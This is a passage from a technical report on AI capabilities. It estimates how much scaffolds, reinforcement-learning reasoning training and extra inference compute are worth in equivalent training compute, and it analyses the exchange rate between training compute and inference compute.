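These calculations are possible because a bare model can write a Python function or answer a trivia question. Davidson and colleagues also describe agents that play Minecraft or operate laboratory equipment, which a bare model can't do. The CEG for these tasks is infinite, as it is for questions about today's date, so an agent that succeeds 5 percent of the time has the same CEG as one that succeeds 95 percent.

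The repair that Davidson and colleagues propose is to compare one agent with another. A simple scaffold then provides the baseline curve, and the CEG measures how much more training compute the simple agent would need to match the better one. The HumanEval results allow a rough trial with Reflexion as the baseline. Moving from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 adds 22.9 points with Reflexion, and replacing Reflexion with LATS adds 15.7 points to GPT-3.5, so

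$$\text{CEG} = 10^{15.7/22.9} \approx 5$$

LATS is worth more than 10× in training compute compared with a plain prompt, but only about 5× compared with an earlier scaffold. Using an earlier scaffold as the baseline gives a finite number for tasks that need an agent, but it doesn't measure the gain from having a scaffold at all. It also requires knowing the training compute of several models that run in the same scaffold, and companies rarely publish that figure for their best models.

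Gai, Block and Risteski (2026), in *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*, tested a scaffold on small open models. The scaffold samples many solutions and repeatedly combines them into new ones. Using 85 calls per problem, Qwen3-1.7B, which has 1.7 billion parameters, solved 43.6 percent of a set of competition math problems. They then trained the same model on transcripts of these runs to solve each problem in one pass, but its score leveled off near 36 percent. A 4-billion-parameter model trained the same way reached the scaffold's score. If the two models had equal amounts of training text, the scaffold was worth at most about 2.4 times the training compute, beyond what the transcripts had taught.

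Gai and colleagues also offer an explanation for the gap. Suppose a model can only determine whether two points in a network are directly linked. A scaffold that calls it repeatedly can follow the links and find out whether any route joins two distant points. They proved, assuming a standard conjecture, that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can't do this for all networks in one pass, even with a short chain of thought. But in their experiments with arithmetic, models that wrote longer chains of thought matched the scaffold's performance. A model that reasons at length may therefore benefit less from a scaffold.

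### Scaffolds on software tasks

Results from older models suggest that the scaffold matters a great deal. *ReCreate* (2026) compares five scaffolds running GPT-4o on the 300 bugs in SWE-bench Lite. The best scaffold fixed 147 bugs and at least one scaffold fixed 184, but only 52 were fixed by all five. *ReCreate* cites the 37 bugs that the best scaffold missed but another fixed as evidence that scaffolds limit what a model can do. Luck probably explains some of those 37 fixes, because Brown and colleagues found with a DeepSeek model that five attempts with the same scaffold also fix more bugs than one.

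More recent models seem to depend less on the scaffold. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collects scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 bugs that people checked for clear descriptions and fair tests. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 52.8 percent with mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold, and 63.7 percent with its developer's scaffold, a gap of 10.9 points. The later Gemini 3 Pro scored 74.2 and 76.2 percent, a gap of 2 points. The settings were not always the same, and two models are too few to establish a trend.

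*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports a more careful comparison, in which three open-weight models attempted 642 programming tasks in three scaffolds. Mini-SWE-agent offers only a command line, while Pi and OpenCode add tools for reading, searching and editing files.

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Pi | OpenCode | Hard tasks solved, out of 51 (same order) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% | 43, 44, 44 |
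| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% | 45, 41, 45 |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% | 29, 21, 32 |

The choice of scaffold explained 0.3 percent of the variation in success, and the choice of model 2.7 percent. But the two stronger models had success rates so close to 100 percent that no scaffold could have added much. Inkling had more room to improve, and on the hard tasks its success rate ranged from 41 percent with Pi to 63 percent with OpenCode. Token use also varied by scaffold, with Kimi K3 using 1.3 million tokens per solved task with Pi and 2.6 million with mini-SWE-agent.

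A scaffold can also make a model worse. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) tests models on writing individual functions. A 32-billion-parameter model fine-tuned for agent work scored 66.6 without a scaffold and 39.6 in one that allowed ten steps. With 75 steps it scored 63.5, so much of the loss came from running out of steps. The 7-billion-parameter version improved from 5.9 without a scaffold to 24.5 with the ten-step one.

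Simple scaffolds face a harder test against commercial coding agents, which companies have put far more work into. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compares two of these agents with the research organization's own general-purpose scaffolds. The time horizon is the length of task an agent completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in ReAct, and GPT-5 in Codex and in Triframe, which generates several possible actions at each step and carries out the one it rates highest.

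METR recalculated the time horizons on many random resamples of the data to see how much chance could affect the result. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7 percent of the resamples, and Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5 percent. Neither difference was statistically significant. Giving Claude Code four times as many tokens hardly changed its time horizon.

The commercial agents may have been at a disadvantage because people mostly use them interactively. At the end of many runs, GPT-5 in Codex offered further help, although there was no user. METR also didn't test the version of GPT-5 made for Codex, though it doubts that using it would have more than doubled the time horizon.

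### Would better scaffolds reveal much more?

Those who expect large hidden abilities point out that people kept finding new uses for GPT-3 long after its release. Developers now move on to the next model quickly, so they may leave many of each model's abilities undiscovered. Others argue that developers already train models by reinforcement learning to use tools, check their work and recover from mistakes, so a scaffold that imposes these habits adds little. The software results support the second view, but developers have also put the most effort into software.

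The evidence from other tasks is more mixed. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models in three scaffolds on questions that require browsing the web and reading files. Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold, but the results did not support this. On the harder questions, the best and worst scaffolds for Claude Opus 4.7 were 28 points apart, compared with 6 for GPT-5.5.

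The 28-point gap is probably an overestimate. It leaves out attempts that a software fault interrupted, and counting those as failures halves the gap. ReAct, the weakest scaffold for Opus on these questions, also had different web tools from the other two. Starace also turned off the models' reasoning modes, which could have done some of the planning that the other scaffolds provided.

*Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) describes a small change to an agent's prompt, with no change to its tools. The new prompt raised average scores in all four setups on ARC-AGI-3, a collection of unfamiliar games, and in seven of eight comparisons on mazes. The advantage persisted with the recent GPT-5.6 Sol. On Terminal-Bench, which consists of command-line tasks, the changes in score were small, some up and some down. The new prompt also used more tokens, so some of the improvement may come from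 extra inference compute.

A stronger model can also write scaffolds for a weaker one. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), scaffolds written by stronger models greatly improved GPT-5.4-mini's scores on questions about what other people know and believe, and helped more than those GPT-5.4-mini wrote for itself. So even if today's scaffolds all perform about equally well with a model, a later scaffold could still improve that model's performance.

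## Training models to reason at length

Chain-of-thought prompts, votes and scaffolds don't change a model's parameters. A reasoning model gets a similar kind of gain from further training that teaches it to write a long chain of thought before it answers. OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first well-known reasoning model, in September 2024.

### How the training works

The main method is reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model learns from rewards for its own output instead of from text to imitate. With math problems, it can work like this:

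1. The model writes several solutions to a problem with a known answer.
2. A program compares each final answer with the key and gives a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. An algorithm adjusts the parameters so that the right solutions become more probable and the wrong ones less probable.
4. The adjusted model writes solutions to new problems, and the cycle repeats many times.

A common version of step 3 compares each solution with the average for the same problem:

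$$\Delta\theta \propto \sum_i (r_i - \bar{r})\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i)$$

Here θ is the model's parameters, r_i is the reward for solution y_i, and r̄ is the average reward. The last factor is the direction to move the parameters to make y_i more probable. If two of eight solutions are right, the average is 0.25, so each right solution gets a weight of 0.75 and each wrong one a weight of −0.25. If all eight are wrong, every weight is zero and the problem does not change the parameters. A problem is therefore useful only if the model already solves it occasionally, and training then makes those successes more common.

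The reward depends only on the final answer, so developers don't have to show the model how to reason. Chains of thought that check a result or abandon a failing approach are more likely to reach the right answer, so training makes them more common, and the chains grow longer. Developers can also supply examples of good reasoning. AI Futures Project's *Making sense of OpenAI's models* guesses that OpenAI combined RL on automatically graded problems with fine-tuning on high-quality data.

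In RL, a model gets one grade for a solution of thousands of tokens, which gives it very little to learn from. The philosopher Toby Ord estimates in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) that RL provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per operation as pretraining, which tests the model on every token. Developers could tolerate this inefficiency because they started with so little RL. Ord puts the total training compute of the first reasoning models at about 1.01 times that of their base models. OpenAI then trained o3 with ten times as much reasoning compute as o1, according to The Decoder's *Compute scaling drives reasoning model gains but cannot last forever*. On Ord's figures, that increase would raise the total only to about 1.1 times the base model's compute.

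RL could be scaled up without adding much to total training compute for only a short time. In July 2025, xAI showed a chart suggesting that its Grok 4 had used as much compute for RL as for pretraining. Starting from equal amounts, using ten times as much RL compute multiplies total training compute by (1 + 10)/(1 + 1), or 5.5.

### Why the gain is hard to classify

Wei and colleagues could give the same PaLM model a plain prompt or a chain-of-thought prompt, so the difference in score came from the prompt. The effect of reasoning at length is harder to isolate in reasoning models, because the habit is partly in their parameters. Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI found in *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025) that Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, even with "extended thinking" turned off.

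Plain models also learn from reasoning models. DeepSeek trained V3, its plain model, partly on the output of an early version of R1, its reasoning model. A comparison of R1 with V3 would therefore miss the part of the gain that V3 already has. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* adds that heavier use of RL, larger inference budgets and long chains of thought arrived within a few months of each other, so sorting models into "reasoning" and "non-reasoning" is somewhat arbitrary.

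The compute-equivalent gain (CEG) leaves out both the one-time compute used for reasoning training and the extra compute used to generate the much longer answers that result. A reasoning model's CEG means little without its token limit, since the same model scores higher when it thinks for longer.

### Epoch AI's estimate

Ho and Berg estimated the compute-equivalent gain (CEG) from a baseline curve, but used a sigmoid (an S-shaped curve) instead of a straight line. They fitted it to the scores and estimated training compute of one family of models, such as OpenAI's GPT series. They paired each reasoning model with the non-reasoning model it probably came from.

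A sigmoid that runs from 0 to 100 percent has the form

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k(\log_{10} C - m)}}$$

where k sets the steepness and m is the logarithm of the compute at which a model scores 50 percent. If the plain model lies on the curve and scores p, and the reasoning model scores p*, then

$$\text{CEG} = 10^{[\ell(p^*) - \ell(p)]/k}, \qquad \ell(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Unlike the straight line behind the Minerva figures, this curve flattens near zero. But it also flattens near 100 percent, where a small difference in score represents a large difference in compute. If going from 50 to 60 percent takes 3 times the compute, going from 85 to 95 percent takes about 27 times. If the plain model scores above the curve, as a recent model with better methods might, the calculation also includes that existing advantage in the gain from reasoning.

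On GPQA Diamond, a PhD-level science test, the method gives o1 a CEG of about 9 over GPT-4o. Ho and Berg repeated it on the hardest level of MATH and on OTIS Mock AIME, a practice version of an American competition exam. They also tried o1-preview, o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, comparing the last with the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The estimates range from 1 to 100 and centre on around 10. They varied considerably by test. With a budget of 64,000 tokens, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a CEG four times higher on Mock AIME than on GPQA Diamond. Some other tasks, such as creative writing, showed little benefit.

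Ho and Berg think the reasoning models most likely took less than 20 percent more training compute than their predecessors. They also say the gain from reasoning training is plausibly larger than the gain from the transformer, at least on these tests. It is doubtful that this holds in general, because the transformer's advantage grows with compute.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet can run with extended thinking on or off, so its gain could also be split in two. The step from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 3.7 with thinking off was meant to show the effect of the training, and turning thinking on showed the effect of longer reasoning. The two contributed about equally, which for a tenfold gain means about 3.2× each, since the factors multiply. Turning on extended thinking multiplied output tokens by another 10 to 20, on top of the earlier doubling or tripling.

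### How reliable the estimate is

The companies had not said which plain model each reasoning model came from, so Ho and Berg had to guess the pairs. They considered o3 the most speculative case, because OpenAI may have built it on GPT-4.1 instead of GPT-4o. Figures from late 2026 make most of the guesses more plausible. Pachocki published the pretraining losses of OpenAI's models, and Kaplan responded by publishing Anthropic's. Pretraining loss does not depend on the RL stage, so two models built on the same base should have the same loss. A Japanese summary of Kaplan's article, oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), lists some of the losses next to scores on a general index of capabilities.

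| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

Cotra and Denain calculated that loss on OpenAI's test fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, so the difference in loss between GPT-4o and o3 equals about a month of progress. According to the same summary, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, its October 2024 update and Claude 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly equal losses, although their index scores were 130, 133 and 140. Equal losses don't prove that two models share a pretraining run, but they make it hard to attribute o1's lead over GPT-4o to a much better base model.

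These figures also allow a rough check using the method of pairs. GPT-4.5 had a lower pretraining loss than o1 but also scored lower on the index, so o1's CEG on this index should exceed the ratio of GPT-4.5's training compute to GPT-4o's. OpenAI has published neither compute figure. If the ratio were 10, a straight line through the two plain models would give o1 a CEG of 10^(15.5/10), or about 35. That is above Ho and Berg's central figure but well within their range, and it would include gains from every other improvement OpenAI made after pretraining.

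The shortage of data is a more serious problem. Ho and Berg could apply their method to only two companies' models. They had too few plain models from Qwen, DeepSeek and Grok to fit a good curve, no compute estimates for Gemini, and no clear reasoning model in the Llama family. The test questions may also have been in some models' training data.

Ho and Berg's curve also attributes all improvement among plain models to compute, although methods improved at the same time. Suppose a company releases two plain models a year apart, and the second uses ten times the compute and scores 20 points higher. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* estimates that the training compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold each year, so the second model would have had the equivalent of 60 times the compute. A reasoning model that also gained 20 points would then have a CEG of 60, but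 a curve like theirs would give 10. This probably led Ho and Berg to underestimate the gain. On the other hand, any improvements Anthropic made to Claude 3.7 Sonnet that were unrelated to reasoning would make the gain look too large.

The high end of the range also corresponds to training runs that nobody could carry out. Ho and Berg point out that there isn't enough text for a pretraining run many orders of magnitude larger than Grok 4's. Developers could add text written by models, but that would probably change how scores rise with compute, and then the fitted curve would no longer apply.

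### Ord's argument that most of the gain is longer thinking

In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025), Ord objected to Ho and Berg's even split of the gain between training and thinking time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes more than its predecessor even with extended thinking off, so some of the gain they attributed to training came from longer answers. Ord used Epoch AI's data to compare the two models at equal length.

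Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores lie close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of tokens it uses. Ord extended this line back to the length of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers. The gap at that length between the line and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's actual score is the gain from training alone, and the rest of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's improvement comes from using more tokens.

| Test | Gain from training at equal length | Gain from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
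|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

If these shares applied to the logarithm of a tenfold CEG, training would account for about 1.5× on MATH and 2.4× on GPQA Diamond, instead of 3.2×. The Mock AIME figure is the least certain, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored close to zero on that test, and a straight line is unreliable in that range. Ord found that an S-shaped curve gives training a larger share on Mock AIME, but the share from longer reasoning is still considerably larger.

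A company spends compute on training once and on inference with every answer. On MATH, the longest chains of thought used about 30 times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers. Suppose a company spends one unit of compute on training a model and one on running it. If it switches to a reasoning model that takes 1.01 units to train and 30 times as much compute to run, its total rises from 2 units to about 31.

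Ord's comparison is better than the original one because it holds length constant. But the shares it assigns to training and longer reasoning depend on which is added first. Training without longer reasoning adds 6 points on MATH, and longer reasoning then adds 28. Neither analysis measured what Claude 3.5 Sonnet would gain from 30 times as many tokens without the training, for example by voting among 30 answers. If it would gain very little, nearly all of the 34 points depend on the training, and 28 of them also depend on the extra tokens. Ord accepts that RL taught the model to use long chains of reasoning, and later suggested that this may be RL's most important legacy for language models. The 82 percent is therefore a good guide to how much of the gain requires extra tokens whenever the model is used, but it doesn't mean that developers could have had that much of the gain without RL.

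The result also comes from only one pair of first-generation models. Later training improved scores at equal length. Ord reports that o3 needed about three times as many tokens as GPT-5 to match it on SWE-bench and GPQA Diamond, and that o1 was at a similar disadvantage to o3. Some of this improvement may come from changes other than RL. Ord still expects most future gains from RL to require more tokens, because raising a score takes a much larger increase in RL compute than in inference compute.

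### Can inference become a lasting improvement?

A model uses compute every time it writes a long chain of thought, but developers can reuse the result as training data. A model reasons at length about a problem, the developer keeps the good solutions, and a second model learns to reach the same answers with less reasoning. That model can then reason at length about harder problems, and the process can start again. Ord (2025) considered this possibility in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, and thought that rapidly scaling up inference during training could have effects ranging from a revival of pretraining to a form of recursive self-improvement.

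Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees with Ord's later essays that longer outputs account for much of what RL makes possible, but argues that the added inference cost doesn't last. Developers can train smaller models on a strong model's reasoning, and they can train models to reason more concisely, as Anthropic did between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to reach 27 percent in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million that December. GPT-5.2's tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell only about threefold. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls 5 to 10 times a year overall, partly because of better hardware.

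This is good evidence that a capability which first appears with a large inference budget soon needs a smaller one. It is unknown how much of the decline comes from reusing inference as training data. Epoch AI also warns that smaller models trained this way tend to be more brittle, and that benchmarks may overstate their abilities. In the experiment by Gai and colleagues, the small model still scored below the scaffold after training on transcripts of the scaffold's runs. Epoch AI acknowledges that falling costs don't help someone who needs the newest capability at once.

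Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* questions whether rising token use is always a sign of inefficiency. If an agent takes on a task that would take a person eight hours instead of four, it will use about twice as many tokens, but its cost relative to the person's wage stays the same. On this view, a gain comes from inference scaling only if the agent's cost rises relative to a person's. Redwood Research suspects that most progress in 2025 came without such a rise, but it illustrates the point with invented data. The argument also doesn't apply to Ord's figures for Claude, because both models answered the same questions.

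Ord's wider account started from the view that pretraining compute had stopped growing, leaving RL and inference to drive progress. That view fits 2025 better than 2026. Since early 2026, pretraining loss at OpenAI has been falling by about 0.156 a year, according to Cotra and Denain. Whatever the cause, base models are improving quickly again. Comparing a 2024 model with a 2026 reasoning model would therefore mix the gain from reasoning with the gain from a much better base model.

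### Estimates since 2025

Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, which lists the organization's work on the subject, included no later CEG estimate for reasoning models as of November 2026. The newer estimates are broader. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looks at the models that reached each level of capability with the least training compute, and finds that the compute required fell by a factor of 16 to 60 per year between 2023 and 2025. Earlier work on pretraining up to 2023 found a factor of about 3 per year.

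Reasoning training probably accounts for part of the difference, as do better data and learning from the output of stronger models. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Ho's best guess for all such progress is about 10 times a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50. Ho says existing estimates don't fully capture improvements after pretraining because companies publish too little about the compute they use there. Separating the effect of RL from that of longer reasoning requires testing both a base model and the reasoning model trained from it at several reasoning lengths. Ord points out that people inside the leading companies could easily do this.

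## The exchange rate between training compute and inference compute

A compute-equivalent gain (CEG) doesn't include the compute needed to run the enhanced model, which varies widely between techniques. Chain of thought let a smaller PaLM beat a larger one with only about 15 percent more inference compute per answer, while a small AlphaCode model with a million samples needed about 33 times as much as the larger model it beat. In both cases a developer would use less compute for training and more for each answer, so the better choice depends on how often people will use the model.

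### Curves of equal performance

On a graph with training compute on the horizontal axis and inference compute per task on the vertical axis, both on logarithmic scales, the points that give the same score form a curve. The curve slopes down to the right because a model trained with more compute needs less inference compute to reach that score. A CEG is the horizontal distance between the small enhanced model, higher up on the left of the curve, and the large plain model that matches it, lower down on the right.

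The slope of the curve is the exchange rate, the number of orders of magnitude (OOMs, or factors of ten) of inference compute that can replace one OOM of training compute. Where the rate is a constant r, training compute T and inference compute I satisfy

$$T^{\,r} \times I = \text{constant}$$

With r = 1, ten times the training compute replaces ten times the inference compute. With r = 1.5, it replaces about 32 times.

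An early measurement comes from Hex, a board game in which two players take turns placing tokens and each tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 neural networks with AlphaZero, a method that learns through self-play and searches a tree of possible moves. Jones then varied how many positions the networks could search before each move, from 1 to 512. On a 9 × 9 board, ten times the training compute replaced about 15 times the search, a rate of 1.18 orders of magnitude of search per order of magnitude of training. Jones was surprised that the two substituted for each other so easily, because searching takes far less compute than training. Jones suggests this is because a search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to prepare the network for all of them.

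The curve becomes horizontal at the lower right, where the network already searches only one position and further training cannot reduce that number. It becomes vertical at the upper left, where more inference compute no longer improves the score and only more training helps. This may happen because a vote has settled on the wrong answer or because the model has practically no chance of finding the right one. The exchange rate therefore applies only to the sloping section between these ends, which is often a few orders of magnitude wide, according to Epoch AI's *Train Once, Deploy Many*.

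### Rates for different techniques

*Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023) estimates the size of the corner for several techniques. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* reproduces the results. The last column of the table is the second number divided by the first.

| Technique | Training compute, OOMs | Inference compute, OOMs | Average rate |
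|---|---|---|---|
| Training a smaller model on more text | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Tree search in games | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1 |
| Pruning (removing the least useful parameters) | about 1 | about 1 | about 1 |
| Repeated sampling, answers costly to check | 1 | 1.45 | 1.45 |
| Repeated sampling, answers cheap to check | 3 | 6 | 2 |

When answers are hard to check, a developer can save at most a factor of 10 in training compute, by using about 28 times the inference compute. When a program can easily check every answer, as with formal proofs, the developer can save a factor of 1,000 by using a million times the inference compute. Easy checking therefore allows much larger savings, but at a worse average rate. Villalobos and Atkinson counted a trade as efficient as long as saving another order of magnitude of one kind of compute took less than six orders of magnitude of the other, so the rate at the end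 of a trade can be much worse than the average.

In the first row, a developer uses 1.2 OOMs more training compute to reduce inference compute by 0.7 OOMs, which can be worthwhile for a product with many users. Most of the techniques in earlier sections do the reverse, adding inference compute to reduce the training compute needed.

The table has no numbers for chain of thought. Villalobos and Atkinson could not estimate a rate because models at the time either wrote out their reasoning or didn't, with no way to adjust how much. They also expected combinations of techniques to save at most 2 to 3 orders of magnitude when checking takes a lot of resources. Techniques that work in the same way interfere with each other. For example, pruning and training a smaller model both reduce the number of parameters.

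Their rule of thumb is that each technique can save about one order of magnitude of one kind of compute in exchange for somewhat more than one of the other. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) simplifies this further by treating the exchange as one for one, so that only the product of training and inference compute matters. Inference compute then has the same diminishing returns as training compute. On the paper's loss curve, each tenfold increase in either one removes about 30 percent of the remaining loss above an unavoidable minimum.

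### When a larger model pays for itself

Suppose a company can reach the same accuracy in two ways. It can train a compute-optimal model with 70 billion parameters that reasons for 1,000 tokens before it answers. Or it can use nine times as much training compute, with three times the parameters and three times the text, to get a model that needs only 100 tokens.

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
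|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 70 billion | 210 billion |
| Training tokens | 1.4 trillion | 4.2 trillion |
| Training compute (6ND) | 5.9 × 10²³ | 5.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Tokens per answer | 1,000 | 100 |
| Inference compute per answer | 1.4 × 10¹⁴ | 4.2 × 10¹³ |

The larger model costs 4.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP more to train and saves 9.8 × 10¹³ FLOP on every question, so it becomes cheaper overall after

$$\frac{4.7 \times 10^{24}}{9.8 \times 10^{13}} \approx 48 \text{ billion questions}$$

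For someone with only a million questions, the smaller model is clearly the better choice, because running it a million times takes 1.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or 0.02 percent of its training compute. But a large company could reach 48 billion answers in 16 months. This assumes 1,000 tokens per answer and about 100 billion tokens a day, which is the amount OpenAI was generating according to its chief executive, Sam Altman, as cited by Epoch AI.

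The break-even point depends heavily on how many tokens the larger model uses per answer. It is at least about 34 billion questions, because the larger model can't save more compute per answer than the smaller one uses. It rises to 336 billion questions if the larger model uses 300 tokens, and grows without limit as that count approaches 333. Above 333 tokens, the larger model uses more compute per answer than the smaller one, so it never breaks even.

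The assumption about length therefore matters, and there is evidence against it. Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, tested five models from the DeepSeek-R1-Distill family, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, on tasks with adjustable difficulty, such as adding a list of numbers or checking whether brackets match. Accuracy fell exponentially as the problems got longer. On addition it fell much more slowly for large models, with a characteristic length of about 26 numbers for the smallest and 364 for the largest. But when the models were right, the larger ones did not use systematically fewer tokens. All five learned to reason from the output of the same DeepSeek model, which may have given them similar habits, so developers may still be able to train large models to be brief, but they can't rely on size alone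 to shorten the reasoning.

A company can also keep the answers short and train a small model for longer. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) gives the example of a developer who wants the quality of a 13-billion-parameter model and expects to process 2 trillion tokens over its lifetime. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on more text can match that quality and save 1.7 × 10²² FLOP, or 17 percent of the total. By the 2N rule, the smaller model saves 2.4 × 10²² FLOP on inference, so the longer training must use up about 0.7 × 10²² of that.

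If a developer can move freely along the sloping part of the curve, there is a cheapest point. Epoch AI imagines a company that spends 1 unit of compute on training and 100 on inference. At a rate of one for one, it could spend 10 on each and serve its users equally well for 20 units instead of 101. More generally, a small step along the curve that raises training compute by 1 percent lowers inference compute by r percent. The total stops falling when those two amounts are equal, so at the cheapest point

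$$T = r \times I$$

Here I is the total inference compute across all questions. With r = 1.45, the company should put 59 percent of its compute into training and 41 percent into inference. With r = 2, the split is two thirds to one third. The split would be more uneven than ten to one only if r were above 10 or below 0.1, and all the estimates are well within that range. Epoch AI concludes that companies should put comparable amounts of compute into training and inference.

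This fits the break-even example. After 48 billion questions, the smaller model has used about 11 times as much compute for inference as for training, which suggests that its developer should have trained more. But a developer has to choose how much to train before it knows the demand. The argument also fails if the curve is already flat, because more training then saves no inference compute, however much the developer uses.

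### An experiment with equal total compute

*Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) directly tested the trade between training and inference compute on 500 MATH problems. It compared a version of PaLM 2 given extra inference compute with a model that had about 14 times as many parameters and answered once.

The smaller model could use its extra compute to revise its answers or to search for a solution using a verifier that scored each step. For revision, Snell and colleagues fine-tuned the model to correct its own wrong answers over a series of attempts. For search, they first trained the verifier on human labels that Lightman and colleagues had collected, but best-of-n sampling easily found wrong solutions that the verifier scored highly. They suspected this happened because GPT-4, rather than PaLM 2, had written the labeled solutions. They therefore switched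 to automatic labels based on how often PaLM 2 reached the right answer when it continued from a given step.

They also sampled 2,048 answers to each question, sorted the questions into five difficulty groups by how often the model was right, and chose the best method for each group. Easy questions benefited most from a series of revisions, since the first attempt usually took roughly the right approach. Hard questions often did better with a mixture of revisions and fresh starts. Choosing the method by difficulty matched ordinary best-of-n with as little as a quarter of the compute, for example with 64 samples instead of 256.

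To make the comparison with the larger model fair, they gave both models the same total compute. A model with M times the parameters, trained on the same text, multiplies both the training cost and the running cost by M. If the smaller model multiplies its inference compute by a factor m instead, the totals are equal when

$$M\,(6ND_{\text{pre}} + 2ND_{\text{inf}}) = 6ND_{\text{pre}} + m \cdot 2ND_{\text{inf}}$$

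where D_pre is the number of training tokens and D_inf is the number of tokens the model would generate over its lifetime without the extra compute. Solving for m gives

$$m = M + 3\,\frac{D_{\text{pre}}}{D_{\text{inf}}}\,(M-1)$$

A rarely used model can therefore be given far more compute for each question. With M = 14, the three levels of use that Snell and colleagues considered give the following budgets.

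| Lifetime inference tokens ÷ training tokens | Extra inference compute per question for the smaller model |
|---|---|
| 0.16 | 258× |
| 0.79 | 63× |
| 22 | 16× |

On easy and medium questions, the smaller model with extra inference compute generally did better than the larger one, especially with light use. On hard questions or with heavy use, the larger model was usually the better use of compute. On the very hardest questions, extra inference compute hardly helped, and even 258 times as much couldn't make up for the missing training. Halder and Pehlevan found a similar pattern in their statistical model, where drawing more samples is a better use of compute than adding training data if the task is easy and the judge is good.

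Several choices favored the smaller model. The larger one answered only once, although a few samples or revisions would probably have helped it too. It also trained on the same amount of text as the smaller one, when a compute-optimal developer would have used more text and fewer parameters. Snell and colleagues also used the answer key to sort the questions. They showed that a verifier's scores can replace the key, but they didn't count the compute for the 2,048 samples this requires, which is much more than the budgets they were comparing. These choices strengthen the evidence that the smaller model fails on the hardest questions and weaken the evidence that it wins on the easier ones.

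### Training a model that will be sampled many times

Snell and colleagues took their models as given. A developer who knows in advance that users will sample many answers could train a different model from the start. Roberts and colleagues worked out which one with what they call Train-to-Test scaling laws. They add a fourth term to the loss formula of Hoffmann and colleagues:

$$L(N,D,k) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + \frac{G}{k^{\gamma}}$$

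Here k is the number of samples, and the loss is the negative logarithm of pass@k, averaged over the problems of a task. The developer has one budget for training and another for inference:

$$6ND \le C_{\text{train}}, \qquad 2Nk \le C_{\text{inf}}$$

The inference budget changes the result because a model half the size can draw twice as many samples for the same compute. If k is as large as the budget allows, k = C_inf/(2N), and the last term of the loss becomes G(2N/C_inf)^γ, which grows with the size of the model. Because the loss now penalizes large models as well as small ones, the best model is smaller than it would be without sampling, and it trains on more text.

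Roberts and colleagues fitted the formula to 106 models with 5 to 901 million parameters, including 21 they had trained themselves on unusually large amounts of text. They chose eight simple tasks for testing because the models were so small. They also fitted a second law that predicts accuracy instead of loss. According to both laws, models should be trained on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. When fitted to only the 85 conventionally trained models, the laws predicted the results of the other 21 with average errors of 2.8 and 8.4 percent.

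The table compares the best overtrained models with the best conventional ones. All used 2.56 × 10¹⁹ FLOP for training and had the same inference budget.

| Task | Overtrained model (parameters) | Conventional model (parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA (guessing the last word of a passage) | 49.9% (37 million) | 27.3% (455 million) |
| Simple arithmetic reasoning | 57.9% (37 million) | 18.4% (901 million) |
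| SciQ (science questions) | 1.2% (37 million) | 0.22% (611 million) |
| SciQ, after fine-tuning on the answers | 66.8% (84 million) | 57.6% (347 million) |

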